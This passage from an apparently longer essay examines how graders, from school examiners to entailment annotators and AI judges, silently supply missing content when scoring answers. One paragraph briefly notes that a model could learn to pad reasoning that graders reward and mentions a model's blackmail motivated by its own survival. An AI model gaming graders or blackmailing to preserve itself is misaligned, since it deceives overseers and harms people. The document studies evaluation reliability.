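| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this for the model's original reasoning, which increased acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a rise from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be chance.

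People who feel they understand how a model reached its answer may still overrate that answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it got there, and 35.6% when they said it had not. Since half the answers were wrong, many of the people who felt they understood must have accepted a wrong one. But it is unclear whether feeling that they understood led people to accept answers, because those who already believed an answer may have been more willing to call its reasoning helpful.

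Misreading how a model reached its answer could raise its scores if graders scored the reasoning steps, as some developers have AI judges do for training. A grader who rewarded steps that seemed to lead to the answer would also reward steps that had no effect on it, and the model could learn to write more of them. In safety work, misreading may instead lead to a wrong prediction. Someone who believed the stated motive for the blackmail might train a model to stop writing about its own survival and expect the blackmail to stop too.

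## Exam marking and other rules on how much a grader may infer

School examiners also read incomplete answers and have to decide whether the candidate knew the missing part. They have a better reason than AI raters to be generous, because an exam is meant to measure what the candidate knows and the written answer is only evidence of that. Someone who asks an AI a question gets only the answer, so a condition left out of it doesn't help her, even if the system could have stated it.

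### Benefit of the doubt

British exam boards let markers give credit for an imperfect answer and record that they have done so. Cambridge International, which sets exams for schools in many countries, tells teachers to write "bod", for benefit of doubt, when an answer "is not wholly satisfactory" but contains enough to earn the mark. Another abbreviation, "s.o.i.", for "seen or implied", covers a point the candidate has made elsewhere, for example in a diagram. OCR (2019), one of England's exam boards, lists BOD among its markers' standard annotations. Cambridge International's *Where can I find more information on how particular annotations are used* explains that these annotations show supervising examiners how a marker reached a decision.

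OCR's *Mark Scheme Breadth in biology* (2022) limits what examiners may infer by telling them to mark strictly to the mark scheme, the list of what earns marks. But it lets them give the benefit of the doubt to a legible answer that the candidate crossed out and did not replace.

An examiner who writes BOD ("benefit of the doubt") has noticed a gap in the answer and recorded the decision to forgive it, so a supervisor can disagree. A rater who fills a gap without noticing it leaves no record for a supervisor to check.

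### What examiners do with an unclear answer

In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) asked six mathematics examiners and six business studies examiners to think aloud while marking GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. For short answers, the examiners often just compared a word or number with the mark scheme, or scanned the page for a key detail. When an answer was unexpected or wrong, they tried to reconstruct what the candidate had been thinking, which Suto and Greatorex call scrutinising.

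In one business studies answer, the candidate named a finance director as a decision-maker, which was not the usual choice. The examiner gave both marks because finance directors sometimes influence key decisions. The candidate had written only that the director dealt with the finances, so the examiner supplied part of the argument. The examiner did this while thinking aloud, which can only capture reasoning that people are aware of. Suto and Greatorex suspect that some judgements start out slow and deliberate and become automatic with practice. Several examiners worried that some of their colleagues made this change too soon. Examiners could therefore stop noticing inferences they once weighed, though the study did not test that.

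Examiners do notice many gaps. Crisp (2007), in *Researching the judgement processes involved in A level marking*, recorded six geography examiners marking A-level papers, which pupils usually take at 18. They complained about missing material ("that doesn't really say why") and sometimes addressed the absent candidate, asking for an example. They commented on missing material more often when marking short answers than essays. Essay questions specify less exactly what an answer must contain, so there are fewer definite gaps to notice. A long chatbot answer is more like an essay, so its gaps may also attract less comment.

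The best evidence that such inferences affect marks comes from Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, had experienced examiners mark papers from 2016 whose original marks schools had challenged. The researchers picked out answers on which the examiners disagreed, discussed them with the examiners and classified the causes. An answer could have more than one cause:

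| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what the candidate knew or meant | 51 | 35 |
| Mark scheme did not settle the mark | 15 | 48 |
| Examiner's attention lapsed | 23 | 2 |
| Examiner broke the marking rules | 21 | 15 |

These answers were chosen because they were hard to mark, so the counts do not show how often examiners disagree in general. The examiners also explained the marks afterwards, and some could not remember which marks they had given.

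Examiners disagreed about small inferences, such as whether "mindset" in a biology answer was close enough to the mark scheme's "psychological effects". Other inferences were larger. One question asked why liver levels of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, would differ between a man with untreated diabetes and a healthy man. The candidate wrote that glycogen levels "would be a lot lower for the healthy man". This is backwards, but some examiners read it as "lower than for the healthy man", which is correct. Between them, the examiners gave this answer every mark from the lowest to the highest.

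Readers made the same kind of correction in Gibson's experiments, where a missing word made a sentence say that the daughter was given to the candle. Here the correction also affected the mark, because some examiners supplied the missing "than" and the answer was worth more with it. The study doesn't establish that they did so silently. One examiner pointed out at the meeting that the word was missing and that its absence changed the meaning, but nobody had asked examiners about it while they were marking. The answer also had long sentences and words that were hard to decipher, so the missing word probably explains only part of the spread in marks.

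Morin and colleagues also found marking errors that only look like generous reading. One candidate wrote that blood "vasoconstricts", when it is blood vessels that constrict. An examiner scanning for the word could award the mark without taking in the rest of the sentence. To find out whether the examiner missed the mistake or repaired it, researchers could ask what the candidate had said was constricting.

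### Measuring how lenient a marker is

A high mark may reflect a good candidate or a lenient marker. Exam researchers separate the two by having several markers score the same work. Suppose three markers each mark the same three candidates out of 20:

| Marker | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Marker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Ben | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Cara | 16 | 13 | 10 | 13 |

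The markers all graded the same candidates, so the differences between their averages come from the markers. The overall average is 11, so Ben is 2 marks severe and Cara is 2 marks lenient. If Ben alone gives a fourth candidate 10 and Cara alone gives a fifth 13, correcting for severity changes those marks to 12 and 11, which reverses the candidates' order.

Real marks are less tidy, and markers rarely all see the same work. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to whatever overlap there is. In the many-facet Rasch model, the chance that a candidate earns a particular mark is

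P(mark awarded) = σ(ability − difficulty − severity)

where σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If a candidate's ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1, an average marker awards the mark 73% of the time. A marker with a severity of 1 awards it 50% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 awards it 88% of the time.

An examiner's severity may vary from one paper to another. Crisp's six examiners marked the same 50 scripts for each of two papers. One examiner was more severe than the others on the first paper, and a different one was more severe on the second. Most normally marked only one of the two papers, so unfamiliarity may have contributed.

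These methods do not detect repair, because they treat leniency as equal for all answers. Suppose an answer that states a necessary condition deserves 10 marks, and one that omits it deserves 6:

| Marker | Complete answer | Incomplete answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and marks strictly | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Reads strictly but adds 2 marks to everything | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Fills in the missing condition | 10 | 10 | 10 |

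The second and third markers both look 2 marks lenient compared with the first. Subtracting 2 marks fully corrects the second marker's scores, but it makes both of the third marker's scores 8, which underrates the complete answer and still overrates the incomplete one. A researcher could spot the third marker by checking whether leniency depends on completeness, but would need to know beforehand which answers were incomplete. If every marker fills in the same condition, none of them looks lenient.

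### What follows from a text

Language researchers faced a similar question when they began testing whether computers could tell if one sentence follows from another. Annotators produced the correct answers by reading a short text and deciding whether it supported a second sentence. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints their guidelines. In the first contest, an inference counted if it was very probable, even if not certain. In the second, it counted if a person with common background knowledge would typically draw it from the text.

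Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued that researchers needed to define more precisely which inferences count. They did not want to restrict annotators to strict logic, so they accepted whatever the author asserts or takes for granted, as well as common implicatures, such as inferring "Not all soldiers were killed" from "Some soldiers were killed". They also accepted fixed, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. But they excluded inferences that depend on a particular situation, such as what a reader would infer from a reference letter that praises only a candidate's handwriting, because the annotators had too little context to draw them reliably.

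Their best argument was that the official answers were inconsistent. One text mentioned BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease". The official answer was that this implied bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, which a reader can conclude only by knowing what BSE stands for. Another text mentioned the "Teen Spirit" coda of the leader of the band Nirvana. The official answer was that this did not imply "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a Nirvana song. Both inferences require outside knowledge, and the rules gave no reason for allowing only one.

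Other answers went beyond the text. Annotators accepted that "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain" implies that green cards are now difficult to get, though something can become harder and still be easy. The annotators may have known that green cards are hard to get and read that into the sentence. A rater who knows about the 90-day visa limit could make the same mistake with an answer that leaves it out.

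Christopher Manning replied in 2006. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, summarises his argument that the task should come naturally to people without training, and that computers should learn the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The strongest point in his favour is that such inferences are useful. One of his examples describes a man who joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992. Anyone searching for Nokia's chief executives would want a computer to find him, although "took the helm" does not strictly mean he held that title. A rule that excluded such inferences would mark systems wrong for understanding a text as its readers do. Zaenen and colleagues' categories are also subtle, and ordinary annotators might apply them no more consistently than the original rule.

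Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that most later datasets followed Manning's approach. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) restates the objection by calling this approach "entailment by democracy". The approach is a reasonable way to study how people use language, but it can't set the standard of correctness because a majority of readers can be wrong.

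Manning's approach also assumes that ordinary readers broadly agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in 2019. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs, with deliberately light instructions, for how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If people differed only through random error, their ratings for each pair should have gathered around one value. For most pairs, one cluster of ratings described the data as well as several did. But where the number of clusters mattered, several usually predicted new people's ratings better than one. These pairs had more than one ordinary reading, and an average rating could fall between them.

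Implicature is one cause of such disagreements. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) explains that annotators who draw the implicature say that the second sentence follows from the first, while those who consider only the literal meaning say that the text does not settle whether it follows.

Later projects allowed some inference but limited or labelled it. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) let raters use common sense and widely held knowledge, but not specialised knowledge or complex reasoning. Raters also had to mark the statement in the text that best supported their verdict. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) keeps both explicit and implied inferences but labels them separately. By its definitions, implied cases make up 3.7% to 15.7% of four older datasets.

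Both sides of the dispute should agree about the visa answer. "You need no visa" does not logically imply a 90-day limit, and an ordinary reader would not infer one. If anything, she would infer that there is no limit. A rater who marks the answer as if it stated the limit therefore breaks both rules, probably because she mistakes her own expertise for common knowledge. A stricter definition will help only if she notices that she is using that expertise. In the Moses questions, people still missed the wrong name when told to read literally.

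### Checking a statement against its source

Raters have less room to use their own knowledge if the question is whether a particular source supports the answer. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). It has two steps:

1. The rater decides whether she can understand everything the statement says, given the conversation before it. She may use that conversation to work out what "it" or "last year" refers to. If something remains unclear, the statement fails and she goes no further.
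2. She decides whether the source supports everything in the statement. The test is whether she could truthfully put "According to this source" in front of it. A statement that is true but has no support in the source fails.

In the first step, the rater may make one kind of inference, based only on the conversation. The agent's reply that mentioned "R07" would fail this step because its reader could not tell what R07 was. In the second step, the rater should not rely on their own knowledge of the subject.

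Suppose a user asks whether she needs a visa for a holiday abroad, and the chatbot answers "No". The first step lets the rater expand this to "You need no visa for a holiday there". If the source gives a 90-day limit for visits without a visa, one rater might decide that it supports the answer, because most holidays are shorter, while another might decide that the answer goes beyond the source. Both would probably pass "You can enter without a visa". Raters following this procedure check whether an answer's claims have support, but not whether the answer contains everything the user needs.

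A large evaluation in 2024 used a similar test. TREC, a series of contests run by the US standards agency NIST, had 45 systems answer questions with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared trained human judges with the AI model GPT-4o. Both read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. For 6,742 sentences, the human judges worked without help:

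| Verdict | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4o and the human judge gave the same verdict 56% of the time (a kappa of about 0.33). When they differed, the human was usually stricter, giving the lower verdict for 31% of all sentences and the higher one for 13%. On other questions, where the human judges saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may be deference. Morin and colleagues similarly found that examiners reviewing a script that already had a mark on it tended to leave the mark alone.

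Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the cases on which the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. When the first judges had worked without help, this person sided with them 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. The sample left out every case on which the first judge and GPT-4o had agreed, so these figures do not measure how well people agree in general. They do suggest that the two humans would have agreed on only about 70% of sentences even if the new judge had accepted all of those easier cases.

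Human judges sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support". Occasionally they chose "full support" when the passage offered none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on what they remembered or understood about the topic. If so, despite their training, they did what the procedure is meant to prevent. But the researchers did not count such cases or ask the judges about them, and a judge who merely skimmed the passage could have made the same error.

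### Marking point by point

A list of required points can catch omissions that a check for support misses. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, doctors wrote criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI model decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

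A similar list for the visa question might award 5 points for saying that tourists need no visa and 8 for stating the 90-day limit. An answer that omits the limit would score 5 out of 13, or 38%. A rater giving one overall score might never think about the limit, but a rater using the list has to check for it.

A list can also help a grader fill in what an answer lacks, because it shows her what the answer should have said. Examiners who accepted "mindset" could see "psychological effects" in the mark scheme. A grader who treats the visa limit as implied will still give the answer 13 out of 13. A list also contains only what its author thought to include, so an expert who takes the limit for granted may leave it off for the same reason that a rater would not notice its absence from an answer.

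In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five raters judge each answer to a question about an article. Raters read the article, said whether the answer was complete or lacked minor, major or all relevant information, listed any missing sentences and explained their verdict. Even with the article at hand, they agreed only modestly on whether an answer was complete, with a kappa of 0.33.

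The researchers then gave GPT-4 each rater's verdict and explanation and had it produce a score out of 100. They tried this with and without a list of how many points to deduct for each kind of omission. Three experts scored a sample of the same explanations using the list. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 12.9 points without the list and 8.1 points with it.

The list made scoring more consistent for gaps that raters had reported, but it could not recover gaps they had missed. Wadhwa and colleagues did not rescore answers that a rater had called complete, because the raters' explanations rarely contained anything that could be used for rescoring. "Complete" verdicts made up 67% of the total, and they would include any case where a rater had filled in all of an answer's gaps without reporting any.

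None of the attribution procedure, the TREC evaluation and HealthBench included a test of whether its rules reduce silent repair. The nearest evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, which found that overall scores followed specific errors more closely when raters had looked for those errors first. That experiment did not distinguish raters who filled in missing content from raters who were not paying attention.

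A proper test would again need complete and incomplete versions of the same answers. One group of raters would give overall scores and another would mark point by point. If marking point by point reduces repair, it should lower the scores of the incomplete versions much more than those of the complete ones. The raters should also report what information about the condition each answer gave the user, because the scores would drop in the same way if marking point by point only made careless raters pay attention.

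### Right answers marked wrong

Strict marking against a list or a model answer can also fail good answers. For example, if a marker checks an AI's physics calculations against human solutions, and one of those solutions contains an error that the AI avoided, the marker will count the AI's right answer as wrong.

Mistakes in the human solutions matter more as systems improve. Suppose 3 of the 50 were wrong and nobody had noticed. A model with 49 right answers could then score as low as 46, and three of its four apparent failures would be mistakes in the human solutions. If a model got only 25 right, such mistakes would account for one or two of its roughly 26 apparent failures, and a researcher could ignore them.

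The exam board OCR tells its markers that correct alternatives and unexpected approaches must earn the marks they deserve. Scrutinising an unexpected answer is partly a way to find out whether it is correct. This takes effort on the writer's behalf, but it is not repair, because the marker only checks what is on the page and adds nothing to it. A grader who instead assumed that a strong model must have been right would also pass its real mistakes.

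The marker can settle a disputed calculation by working through it again. Similarly, a rater can check an answer that seems complete by finding the sentence that states the condition, as the *PropSegmEnt* raters had to find the statement that supported their verdict. If no sentence states the condition, the rater supplied it herself.
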